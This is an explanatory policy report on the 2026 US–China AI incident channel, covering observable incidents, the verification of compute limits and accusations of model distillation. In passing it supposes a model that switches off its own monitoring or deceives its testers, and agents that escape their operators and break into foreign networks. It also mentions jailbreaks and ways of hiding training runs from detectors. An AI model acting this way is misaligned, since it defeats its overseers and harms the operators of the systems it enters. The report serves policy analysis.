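# Government-to-government channels for AI incidents: model theft claims, cyber incidents, infrastructure probing and compute diversion

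## What a government AI incident channel is and what Washington and Beijing have agreed

A government AI incident channel is a standing line of communication between two governments for reporting, or asking about, a specific event that involves artificial intelligence (AI). The United States and China agreed to set one up in September 2026, at the end of Chinese President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington. They have not said publicly which events it covers. Candidates include an AI system breaking into a foreign network, the theft of a model, a hidden foothold in a power grid and the diversion of chips. Each leaves different evidence and calls for a different message.

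*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House released its account in a fact sheet on the summit late on Friday 25 September. China's State Council, the country's cabinet, released its own on Saturday. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes the two passages together, which match almost clause for clause.

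| | White House, 25 September | State Council, 26 September |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose of the talks | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next meeting | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| The channel | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

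The American and Chinese texts differ less than their vocabulary suggests. President Donald Trump's administration uses "super intelligence" to mean what is generally called AI. A reader could otherwise take the American text to cover only systems far more capable than any human, which is what "superintelligence" usually means in the research literature. The White House said the two leaders had agreed on the new term, but the Chinese text still uses "artificial intelligence".

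In the American text, the two countries "established" the dialogue but only "agreed to establish" the channel, so in September they had only committed to creating it. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), the state news agency's bulletin of 26 September, likewise recorded an agreement to establish a channel for "AI-related incidents" and gave no further detail.

### Channel, hotline, dialogue and treaty

An incident channel can carry two kinds of message. In a notification, one government tells the other about an event, whether or not the other has asked. In a clarification request, a government that has seen an event asks the other to explain it. For example, suppose an American company lost control of an AI agent, a system that uses software tools to carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction, and found that it had entered a Chinese network. Washington could notify Beijing. If Chinese engineers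 found the agent first, Beijing could send a clarification request.

American officials have mostly described the first kind. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, thinks either side should be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its own models. That works when a government knows what its companies' systems have done and is willing to admit it. It doesn't help a government that has found an intruder and received no warning, and neither published text mentions questions.

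An incident channel covers one subject, and officials well below the leaders can use it before anyone knows whether there is a crisis. Journalists quickly compared such a channel to the Cold War "red telephone", the link that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963. The comparison is loose, because a leaders' hotline connects heads of government in a crisis and can carry any subject.

In a policy dialogue, unlike an incident channel, officials meet at intervals to compare views on risks and rules, without needing a particular event to prompt them. The new US–China dialogue is a policy dialogue, as is China's dialogue with the United Kingdom. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs said that officials from technology, industry and trade departments used the UK dialogue to discuss the opportunities and challenges of AI and their respective policies. The two kinds of arrangement are easy to confuse.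 An article at China-US Focus called the 2024 government talks an "AI communication channel", although they were about AI risk in general.

*The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bessent presented the channel as a means of communication and not as anything resembling a treaty. The channel is not a treaty, which would bind the parties in law, so a government that kept silent after an incident would break no obligation that either side has published.

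A government AI incident channel is best described as a confidence-building measure, an agreed practice, such as advance notice, that lowers the risk of misreading the other side without limiting its forces. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, applied the term to the whole dialogue, according to the US broadcaster VOA. He also thought the modest results of the September summit might already be close to the most that the relationship can bear. A Tsinghua University scholar warned that one country could mistake another's malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack, according to a summary of her views in the newsletter aisafetychina. She thought a sweeping framework was unrealistic and listed incident communication among the narrow measures worth trying.

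### The path from Woodside to Manhattan

Xi and President Joe Biden agreed to begin an intergovernmental dialogue on AI when they met at Woodside, near San Francisco, in November 2023, according to an account from Fudan University. The two delegations met in Geneva in May 2024. China's summary, published on gov.cn, called the exchange "in-depth, professional and constructive". But China-US Focus, which had not expected any decisions, deliverables or joint statement, wrote that the meeting produced none.

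Explanations differ for why the Geneva talks led nowhere. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, emphasize who attended, and want each government to pair senior officials with technical experts next time. According to a commentary at Project Syndicate, the two governments had starkly different ideas of what an AI dialogue should achieve, and the Chinese delegation objected to US export controls, the rules that restrict which chips and chipmaking machines companies may sell to China. These explanations can all be true, but they suggest different remedies. Better experts won't help much if one side wants to talk about chips while the other is there to discuss accidents.

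One substantive agreement followed in November 2024, when Biden and Xi agreed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to the Czech report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* (Centrum.cz, 2026). The dialogue itself lapsed. In early September 2026, Xiao found it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without official talks, given the growing number of incidents involving advanced systems (*Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, 2026).

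Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 restarted the process. China announced the result first. On 19 May its Foreign Ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that the two presidents had agreed on a government dialogue, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* reported that at about that time the White House had made no formal announcement, and that Trump and Bessent had confirmed the plan only informally. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the summit said that Xi would visit Washington in the autumn. By July officials were planning to hold AI talks before that visit, according to Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026), which cited Reuters.

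Those talks took place on Sunday 20 September at the Manhattan headquarters of JPMorgan, which had lent the space. Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met Vice Premier He Lifeng and the trade negotiator Li Chenggang. Bessent proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. According to Stanciuc, he argued that moving towards more transparency between the first and second AI powers was very important. Beijing did not respond in public at first. The Xinhua report in China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described "candid, in-depth and constructive exchanges" but, as Stanciuc points out, did not mention the American proposal.

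Greer said that the talks excluded export controls on AI chips and semiconductor manufacturing equipment, the subject that Beijing has most consistently wanted to reopen. These controls affect compute, the computing power used to train or run AI models. In July, MacCarthy and Schonander had argued for excluding export controls, open-source policy and access to American models so that the talks could stay on shared technical risks. Excluding export controls removes one of the disputes that burdened the Geneva talks. But the two sides also began by setting aside the AI question on which they already accuse each other most directly, and China got no concessions on export controls in return for agreeing to talk.

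On Monday 21 September, Bessent told CNBC that the two sides had agreed on a formal dialogue with an "incident line". *US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months* (2026) quotes him on the next step, which was to "start discussing protocols" so that both sides could agree on the leading dangers. He said these included uncontrollable agents and non-state actors. The two sides had therefore agreed to the line in principle but had not yet settled the rules for using it.

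The channel seems to be largely the work of the two trade teams, and the leaders themselves seem to have added little. Before the summit, Trump wrote that super intelligence would be a big topic but that he wanted to leave it "exactly where it is", and claimed that China's position was the same, according to the AFP report in Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Xi spoke at the White House of keeping AI under human control. VietNamNet's *Mỹ và Trung Quốc thiết lập đường dây nóng* (2026) reported that Trump said afterwards that they had not spent much time on AI and had mostly discussed his new name for it.

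China's Ministry of Commerce made this formal on 28 September. According to its statement as carried in Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue* (2026), the dialogue falls under the existing economic and trade consultation mechanism, He and Bessent are in charge, and the two had already held its first session. The ministry promised the next session before the end of November. The numbering of these rounds is unreliable, because Beijing had also called the 2024 Geneva meeting a first meeting, and Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* (2026) described the November round as the inaugural one.

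The trade setting has some advantages, since the two lead officials meet often and can reach their presidents. But the same officials were bargaining over a tariff truce due to expire on 10 November, and neither government has said whether the AI line would stay open if the trade talks broke down. Military contacts run separately. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the governments also agreed in September to speed up work on military crisis communications. A software failure that came to look like a military attack could be handled under either arrangement.

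### November 2026: a speech, a summit and a date

Bessent gave his fullest public account on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He said the dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, and repeated that they had agreed to set up a direct channel to alert each other to serious incidents. He also said that Americans should "harbor no illusions" about the differences between the two countries, as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported from Reuters. The reported remarks do not indicate that the channel was already working.

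Six days later the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese entities rent computing power. The Shenzhen summit still went ahead on 19 November. This is modest evidence that the two governments can keep chip controls separate from AI safety talks, at least while both want the meetings to continue.

The presidents reached an understanding about military AI in Shenzhen. Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use the technology. The Straits Times, in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), quoted two versions from the same interview that differ in scope. The first covers "any military decisions that SI makes", while the second covers only a "major military operation", which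 should not begin "without a human being involved". Under the second version, an AI system could still choose individual targets within an operation that a commander had approved. Centrum.cz also asked whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the operation as a whole.

The Chinese account is more general. Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported that Xi told Trump the countries should prevent security risks from AI and ensure that it "remains under human control". Centrum.cz found no mention of limits on military systems in the Chinese Foreign Ministry's report of the meeting. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026), no written statement released after the talks contained the agreement. By 28 November neither side had explained how it would work in practice, according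 to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). The understanding is wider than the nuclear statement of 2024, but it rests on one official's description of a conversation. It also does not cover what either government should do when a system escapes human control, which is the case an incident channel would have to handle.

The next round of the dialogue was to follow the summit. On 21 November, the Taiwanese news site udn reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026) that both sides had confirmed 27 November as the date and that their teams had been working on the agenda and the list of participants. *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a Caixin opinion article of 24 November on what the two sides should discuss next, also described the meeting as upcoming. These articles show that a meeting was planned, but not that it took place on the 27th or that either government can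 yet send a message over the channel.

### What remains unpublished

The largest gap concerns triggers, the conditions under which a government should use the line. Berkowitz observed in September that it was unclear which incidents would qualify and what notifications each side would give. Bessent's descriptions have included national security events, uncontrollable agents and, according to Yeni Şafak, the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors. VietNamNet also listed threats to critical infrastructure among the worries behind the proposal. udn described a channel for major emergencies, which is a higher bar than either official text sets and may be the newspaper's own wording.

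None of these lists mentions the theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which let anyone who has them run it) or chips that end up where the rules forbid them. Both subjects could fit under the word "incident", but there is no public sign that either government intends to include them.

It is also unclear who would staff the channel. In September, VietNamNet, relaying the Russian broadcaster RT, reported that neither government had said which agency would use the channel or how it would operate. In mid-November, EconoTimes found that the governments still had not said publicly who would staff it. He and Bessent lead the dialogue, but their staff would not necessarily run the channel, since a finance ministry is not an obvious place to examine network logs at short notice. Experts have suggested dedicated technical staff, but neither government has announced any.

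Neither government has published a time limit for sending or answering an alert, or any duty that would follow one. The receiving side might only have to acknowledge the alert, or it might have to investigate, order a system shut down, or preserve records. A government deciding whether to report an embarrassing failure would want to know which of these its report would require.

The simplest explanation for the lack of published rules is that they are unfinished, since Bessent said in September that discussion of protocols had yet to start. But the two teams may since have agreed on rules and kept them confidential. Confidential rules could work for the officials who use the channel. They would work less well for AI companies, which often hold the first evidence of an incident and cannot apply a reporting threshold they have not been given.

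## What makes an incident observable

An incident is observable if it leaves evidence that the affected state can examine without access to the other side's laboratories or models. Suppose an AI agent from abroad gets into a hospital's network and locks the patient records. The hospital has login records, a list of the commands that ran and perhaps some files the agent left behind. Investigators can use this evidence to establish what happened, when, and to which machines, though they may not learn whose agent it was or why it attacked.

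Much of what worries people about advanced AI leaves no evidence that another government can see. A foreign government can test a model that is on sale for a dangerous capability, such as writing a program that disables a power station. If the developer is holding the model back, that government depends on what the developer publishes or on spying. Intentions are even harder to see, because a plan to misuse a model may leave no trace until someone acts on it. An internal failure, such as a model switching off its own monitoring during a test, may leave excellent evidence, but only one company has it.

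The best-known international definitions distinguish AI incidents from AI hazards by whether harm has occurred. They come from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy states that does not include China. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an AI incident as an event, or series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads directly or indirectly to harm. This includes harm to people's health, the running of critical infrastructure, legally protected rights (including intellectual property), property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident, which includes near misses.

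The OECD's *Name it to tame it* explains that regulators in different countries need common terms to record failures and learn from them. Who can see the harm matters far more for messages between governments than for that purpose, because a government can only report or ask about what it knows.

Whether an event counts as an incident or a hazard does not determine whether it is observable. If a thief copies a model's weights and nobody notices, the theft is an AI incident in the OECD's sense from the moment it happens, because it violates intellectual property rights, yet the victim has nothing to report. If a water utility blocks an intruding agent at its firewall, nobody suffers harm and the event is only a hazard, but the utility has the logs and its government could send a message the same day. If the developer's staff had stopped that agent before it left the company's network, nobody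 abroad could have observed the near miss.

### Three tests

By definition, an incident is observable if it leaves a trace that the affected state can examine. Two further tests help decide whether an observable incident is a good subject for a channel. One is whether the affected state can attribute the incident, that is, establish who or what caused it and on whose behalf. The other is whether both governments gain from discussing it.

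Attribution is unusually hard with AI because there are more possible culprits. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) notes that it may be unclear whether an incident is attributable to an AI system or to its user, owner or manufacturer. The hospital's logs might show commands arriving faster than a person could type them. That would suggest software issued them, but it wouldn't show whether somebody ordered the attack. Investigators might also trace the agent to a rented server and get no further.

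If an event fails the attribution test, the affected state can still raise it through the channel, as long as it requests clarification and doesn't make an accusation.

Whether an exchange benefits both governments depends partly on the event and partly on the rules. Both benefit from sharing information if an agent has escaped its operator and might attack either of them next, or if a criminal group has made its attack look like the work of a state. But a government may refuse even a useful exchange if it thinks the other side has written the terms. According to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University supports mutual exchange on safety incident reporting but warns that China would not accept "being folded passively" into compliance frameworks that the United States alone had defined.

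The table applies the tests to six invented events.

| Invented event | Trace the affected state can examine | Attribution | Gain for both governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI agent locks patient records in a foreign hospital | Logs, files and failed systems | Partial: perhaps a server, seldom the person behind it | High, if neither government wanted the attack |
| A water utility blocks a foreign agent that is trying passwords | Logs of the attempts | Weak after a single attempt | Some, unless one of the governments ordered it |
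| A thief copies a model's weights and nobody notices | None | None | None until somebody finds out |
| A company carries out a very large undeclared training run | Perhaps a building seen from above, but not the work inside | The building's owner, perhaps | Little, unless both have agreed to declare such runs |
| A laboratory test shows that a model could shut down a power grid | None abroad | The developer knows which model it is | Some, as a general warning |
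| A model deceives its testers in a laboratory | None abroad | Uncertain even for the developer | Some, but the developer has reasons to stay silent |

Only the incidents at the hospital and the water utility are clearly observable, but they aren't necessarily the most important events in the table. Many safety researchers would worry more about the model that deceives its testers, because those tests are supposed to catch the other problems before release.

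An event's place in the table can also change. The stolen weights become observable to the developer if its engineers later find an unexplained transfer in old logs. The undeclared training run is harder to place because it has not harmed another state, so a state watching it is not yet, strictly, an affected state. Calling the run undeclared also assumes a duty to declare it, and the United States and China have announced no such duty towards each other. Still, a training run of that size needs a large building and a lot of electricity, so it is the one event in the table that a state might detect on another's territory.

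### What a state can see for itself

Arms-control negotiators have long had to ask what one state can check without the other's help. They call the tools for such checks "national technical means", chiefly satellites and other sensors that a state operates itself. Article XII of the *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972), between the United States and the Soviet Union, legally protected these tools. Each side agreed to use its own means to check compliance, not to interfere with the other's, and not to impede them through deliberate concealment. According to Michael Krepon, this treaty and its companion agreement on offensive weapons were the first arms-control agreements to protect monitoring satellites.

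Analysts could use satellite photographs to check compliance with some of the treaty's limits. For example, each side could deploy new early-warning radars only along the edge of its territory and facing outward, and both conditions are visible in a photograph. Purpose is harder to judge that way. Article XIII created a Standing Consultative Commission, in which the two sides could raise situations "which may be considered ambiguous" and volunteer information.

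Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) conclude in *How to Catch a GPU* that satellites reliably find data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s (an Nvidia chip that researchers use as a unit of AI computing power). These sites are recognisable by their cooling equipment, because a cooling-tower array is out of place beside a building of only 2,000 square metres. Smaller sites are harder to recognise. A site that draws a tenth as much power can use the same chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container.

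The 10-megawatt figure is based on a single open analysis, in which an image classifier found every facility above that size and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies may do better, but the figure is for facilities that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out actively concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think sites at the upper end would be difficult to hide.

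The timing of the search also matters. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that satellite images combined with supply-chain checks would probably reveal the construction of an underwater data centre, but that the finished site would be much harder to detect. Maintenance might still reveal it.

A photograph of a data centre would not show whether its chips were training a new model or answering customers' questions. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) proposes using the site's power use to tell the difference. During training, thousands of chips compute together and pause about once a second to exchange results, so power use rises and falls in a rhythm. The proposed detector tracks that rhythm as it drifts.

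On simulated data, the detector caught at least 96 per cent of training runs when the operator made no attempt to hide them, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. The best of eight hiding strategies concealed training in up to 73 per cent of five-minute observations, but over a full day the detector still caught at least 87 per cent of such runs. In small-scale training, hiding also required 93 to 267 per cent more computing power to reach the same result. Kimpson and colleagues have not yet tested the method on a real facility with many chips, and other machinery with a similar rhythm can trigger the detector.

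More importantly for a channel, someone has to attach the meter to the facility's power supply, which a state can't do on a rival's territory without permission or a covert operation. But the evidence at the hospital is already on the affected state's own territory, so that state can examine it without anyone's consent.

### Reporting incidents and limiting capabilities

This difference largely explains why an incident channel is easier to agree on than a limit on what either side may build. Proposals for such a limit typically forbid training a model with more than a set number of arithmetic operations. The strict ceilings that Koopmanschap and Barten collected from four proposals range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations, a thousandfold spread.

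Whatever the ceiling, each government would need evidence that the other was keeping to it everywhere. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes two tasks for inspectors. They would have to confirm that declared uses of large-scale computing were what the operator claimed and met the rules, and that there were no undeclared uses anywhere in the country, in either known or hidden data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten consider the second task the part most likely to fail as the amount of computing needed for a dangerous model falls. They estimate that, after further tracing, on the order of a million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips would still have no known owner.

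Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways of checking: security features built into chips, taps on the network between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They list only intelligence as possibly feasible for one state acting alone, and call its effectiveness unclear. States could probably get around the hardware methods until research has advanced considerably. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) argues that more access, such as physical inspections of data centres, can often replace missing technology.

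*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2020) argues that the main obstacle to arms control is monitoring, which must reveal enough to assure the other side of compliance without revealing so much that it threatens the inspected state's security. An inspector in an AI data centre would work close to the model weights, which are among the things a rival would most like to steal.

Incident reporting avoids most of this trade-off because the affected state inspects its own machines. Some of it remains, because a government that asks about an intrusion reveals that its defenders can detect it, and one that warns of a runaway agent reveals something about how its companies' systems work. But each government can decide how much to disclose about each incident. Rivals also sometimes accept agreements with little monitoring. In her book on arms control between adversaries, Vaynman finds that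 states which had relied on informal understandings may turn to such agreements when domestic politics becomes uncertain.

The corresponding weakness is that reporting incidents doesn't restrain anyone. A lack of reports would also be poor evidence of safety. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* makes a similar point about an agreement that restricts AI development, saying that an absence of incidents would only weakly support relaxing it. An interested party could also stage incidents to keep the restrictions in place. Staged incidents could likewise mislead two governments that relied on incident reports to judge each other.

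Incident reporting can also come before limits without replacing them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) places secure communication channels between senior AI and cybersecurity officials in the second of its four stages, before negotiations over a ban on the largest training runs. A government that accepts the channels may still reject the ban.

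### The argument for starting with observable incidents

The case for giving a new channel observable incidents as its first subject rests on four premises:

1. The affected state can establish the event for itself.
2. Both governments prefer to learn of such events early.
3. A notice changes how the other government responds.
4. Disclosure costs a government less than silence.

If these premises hold for some class of events, both governments have their own reasons to use the line, and neither needs to trust the other much. Each premise faces a serious objection.

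Proof that an incident happened does not necessarily show who or what caused it. The hospital can prove that an agent got in, but the same logs might fit an escaped system, a criminal gang or an intelligence service. In Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*, Kyle Chan writes that an attacker could also disguise an operation to look as if it came from another country. A government that correctly detected an incident but blamed the wrong actor might be more dangerous than one that had noticed nothing.

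Chan proposes using a channel to clarify the source of an incident before the crisis grows, much as Washington and Moscow could use their 1972 commission. The affected state can point to the event as a solid reason for asking about its uncertain cause. The answer may still be false, so how far a government should believe a claim that an attack was an accident depends on the technical evidence that comes with it.

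The preference for early news is hard to satisfy because harm often occurs before anyone notices the incident. By the time a hospital notices that its records are locked, it may already have cancelled operations. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) tested eight criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response by applying them to ten incidents. The criteria worked reliably for sudden, severe events in which AI's part was identifiable, such as an AI-assisted espionage campaign by a state. They were less reliable for near misses and for harm that accumulates from many small events. Gomez and colleagues also point out that a developer may see the start of a problem, such as the loss of its weights, but never see the harm that follows elsewhere.

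If the developer sees the agent leave and the hospital sees it arrive, a notification from the developer's government could reach the hospital's government before the damage is done. The framework that Gomez and colleagues tested calls for immediate escalation, without waiting for confirmed harm, when weights leak, when a developer loses control of a system, or when a model helps someone towards a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. A channel should therefore use observability to decide what a government may ask about, but not to restrict what it may volunteer. Slow, diffuse harms fit the policy dialogue better, because there is no particular moment to send an alert.

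If Washington told Beijing that an AI agent was out of control and explained how to recognize and block it, Chinese defenders could act sooner and would have less reason to prepare a counterattack. But the most serious failures may be known only inside the laboratory where they occur. If a model deceives its testers and the company doesn't disclose what it found, no foreign government receives a notice, so a channel that handles moderate accidents well could still miss the early signs of a catastrophe.

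This objection is largely right. A failure that does damage abroad must eventually leave the laboratory, and the channel becomes useful then, but that may be too late. Voluntary notices would help a little, and domestic rules requiring companies to report internal failures would help more. AI safety cooperation therefore can't be limited to observable incidents. The objection is a weaker reason to begin with laboratory failures, because a rival could neither detect nor confirm them.

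The claim that a government loses less by disclosing an incident than by staying silent depends most directly on how likely the other side is to discover it. If the other side is likely to find an intruding agent anyway, silence only delays the discovery briefly and makes it look worse. The claim fails when the other side will probably never find out, because silence then does the government little harm. It also fails for some events that are already public, because certain claims are accusations rather than reports of a shared risk.

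The US government, for example, accused Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, of covertly copying an Anthropic model by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, and of using banned Nvidia chips. The OECD's *US Accuses China's Moonshot AI of Stealing Anthropic Model*, an entry in its incident monitor with an AI-generated assessment, classifies the matter as an AI incident because of the alleged violation of intellectual property. This classification does not settle the dispute between the two governments. Confirming the charge could expose a Chinese company to penalties, denying it carries little risk for Beijing, and the evidence for distillation is contestable.

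Governments could keep model theft claims out of the channel, much as the September talks set aside export controls. A less drastic option is to admit them only as requests for clarification about a specific event, backed by evidence the receiving government can check. Washington could then ask about a particular set of accounts or transfer of data, but it would have to raise a general charge of theft elsewhere.

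## Claims of model theft

"Theft" of an AI model can mean three different acts: someone copying the model's weights, an employee leaving with a developer's secrets, or a rival company opening accounts with the developer, querying the developer's model millions of times and training its own model on the answers. The third is called unauthorised distillation, and the American accusations against Chinese AI companies in 2026 are mainly about this. The US government needs to know what evidence exists and who holds it before it can usefully ask China about any of these acts.

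### Three acts, three kinds of evidence

A thief who copies weights must move very large files out of the developer's systems. The developer, or the cloud company that stores the files, may find records of who opened them, a stolen password used at an odd hour, or a large transfer to an unfamiliar address. Breaking in violates the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which prohibits unauthorised access to computers, and weights that a company keeps secret are probably trade secrets. If the US or Chinese government stole weights to help its own companies, it would also break the pledge against commercial cyber theft that the two governments exchanged in 2015.

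An insider is harder to spot because he already has permission to open the files. His employer may notice that he downloaded far more than his job required or copied documents to a private account, but a new employer abroad may hold the evidence of what he did with them. He breaks his employment contract and, if the material is a trade secret, the US Economic Espionage Act. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that American prosecutors indicted a former Google engineer in 2024 over the company's AI trade secrets. An indictment at least obliges a government to set out specific charges that the defendant can contest in court.

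A company can distil a rival's model without permission by querying it as any customer would, without access to the weights, so the evidence is in the service's records. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, sorts these records into four kinds: what the customer asked, who the customer claimed to be, where the requests came from, and how the customer behaved over time. The developer sees all four when customers use its service directly. When they use the model through Amazon's cloud, Amazon has the records and the developer may see almost nothing. Resellers who pool many customers' requests know who their customers are but don't have to disclose this.

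On the facts alleged, the conduct is a breach of contract and probably a fraud, but whether to call it "theft" is disputed. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, does not sell access to Claude in China, so a Chinese company that gets in through false accounts breaks its terms of service. Criminal law is less settled. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* treats whether a model's answers can be trade secrets as a novel question, and suggests that computer-fraud law may fit better because the accounts used false credentials. CNAS thinks some of the conduct is also wire fraud. Critics of the American accusations point out that nobody holds copyright in a model's output (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*).

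### How distillation works

A developer that wants to distil another model first picks a skill, such as fixing bugs in large programs. It writes thousands of problems that exercise the skill, or asks the stronger model (the "teacher") to write them. It collects the teacher's answers, plus its step-by-step reasoning if it can get it, and removes duplicates and mistakes. Then it trains its own model (the "student") on what is left, adjusting the student's weights to raise the probability it assigns to each successive word of the teacher's text. After enough examples, the student tends to answer new problems much as the teacher would.

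The teacher model can also score the student model's attempts at problems, and training then reinforces whatever scored well. The student learns from the teacher's judgement without imitating its prose, so a later comparison of the two models' writing might find no resemblance.

Most distillation is routine. Developers distil their own large models into smaller ones that are cheaper to run, and OpenAI sells tools that let business customers do the same. The Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, used distillation techniques for its open model Olmo 3. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that the Trump administration treats small-scale or authorised distillation as normal, but describes it as theft when a company does it on an industrial scale through fraudulent accounts or other evasion. The technique is the same in both cases, so an investigator has to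 prove that the company lacked permission.

### What the companies disclosed

The most detailed public figures come from Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published on 23 February 2026. Anthropic said that three Chinese developers had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

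Anthropic said it had identified each company with high confidence. It traced the DeepSeek accounts to particular researchers, and matched metadata from the Moonshot requests to the public profiles of senior staff there. It linked the MiniMax traffic to the company's infrastructure and checked the timing against MiniMax's published product plans. When Anthropic released a new model during the MiniMax campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms.

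Anthropic's post describes these records without reproducing them, so outsiders have to take the attribution on trust. The totals also depend on a judgement about which requests to count. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. Anthropic competes with these companies and uses the findings to argue for tighter export controls on chips, so it has an interest in the outcome. Still, the account is specific, and a company that invented named researchers would run a serious risk of exposure.

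The three companies' gains are harder to estimate. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute estimated that the 16 million exchanges contained between 150 billion and 400 billion tokens, the word fragments in which models process text. CNAS compares this with the 6.4 billion tokens that the research group Epoch AI thinks DeepSeek used to fine-tune its R1 model. It concludes that even a third of the total would be larger by orders of magnitude, though the factor is roughly 8 to 21. Anthropic's figures, which cover only the accounts it caught, also show a very uneven split. If exchanges were equally long across the three campaigns, DeepSeek, the most famous of the three companies, got the least, between 1.4 billion and 3.8 billion tokens, which is less than the R1 set. MiniMax got well over 100 billion.

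OpenAI made a similar complaint that month in a memorandum to the House of Representatives committee on China. In the passages Just Security quotes, OpenAI said DeepSeek employees had written code to collect its models' outputs automatically and had bypassed its restrictions using third-party routers that hid where requests came from. Google's threat-intelligence team reported over 100,000 prompts in a single attempt to extract its Gemini model's reasoning, but did not name a culprit. The companies' reports are partly independent because each company used its own logs.

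### From the April memo to the September advisory

On 23 April Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, took up the companies' complaint in a memorandum to federal agencies, accusing foreign entities, mainly in China, of deliberate, industrial-scale distillation. ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’* quotes his description of "tens of thousands of proxy accounts" and of jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into ignoring its restrictions. The memo offered companies help with sharing information and coordinating their defences, and Fudan University's summary adds that the government would explore ways to hold the foreign actors to account. A State Department cable then warned other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax by name, as TechRadar's *‘Extraction and distillation’* reported.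 The Chinese embassy called the White House charge "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns*.

The NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, gave the fullest government account on 8 September in a joint advisory with the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). WaterISAC, the security information-sharing body for American water utilities, lists the advisory as AA26-251A. The agencies accused the three companies that Anthropic had named, as well as Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI. They said the campaigns had run since at least late 2024 and had taken billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok.

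SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists the charges by company. Z.AI, for example, allegedly took billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to teach its models to reason step by step. The agencies also described a grey market of "transfer stations", resellers that offer American models at a fraction of the official price and hide who is sending the requests. When one route closed, the companies' software switched to another, and some of it stripped identifying details from requests.

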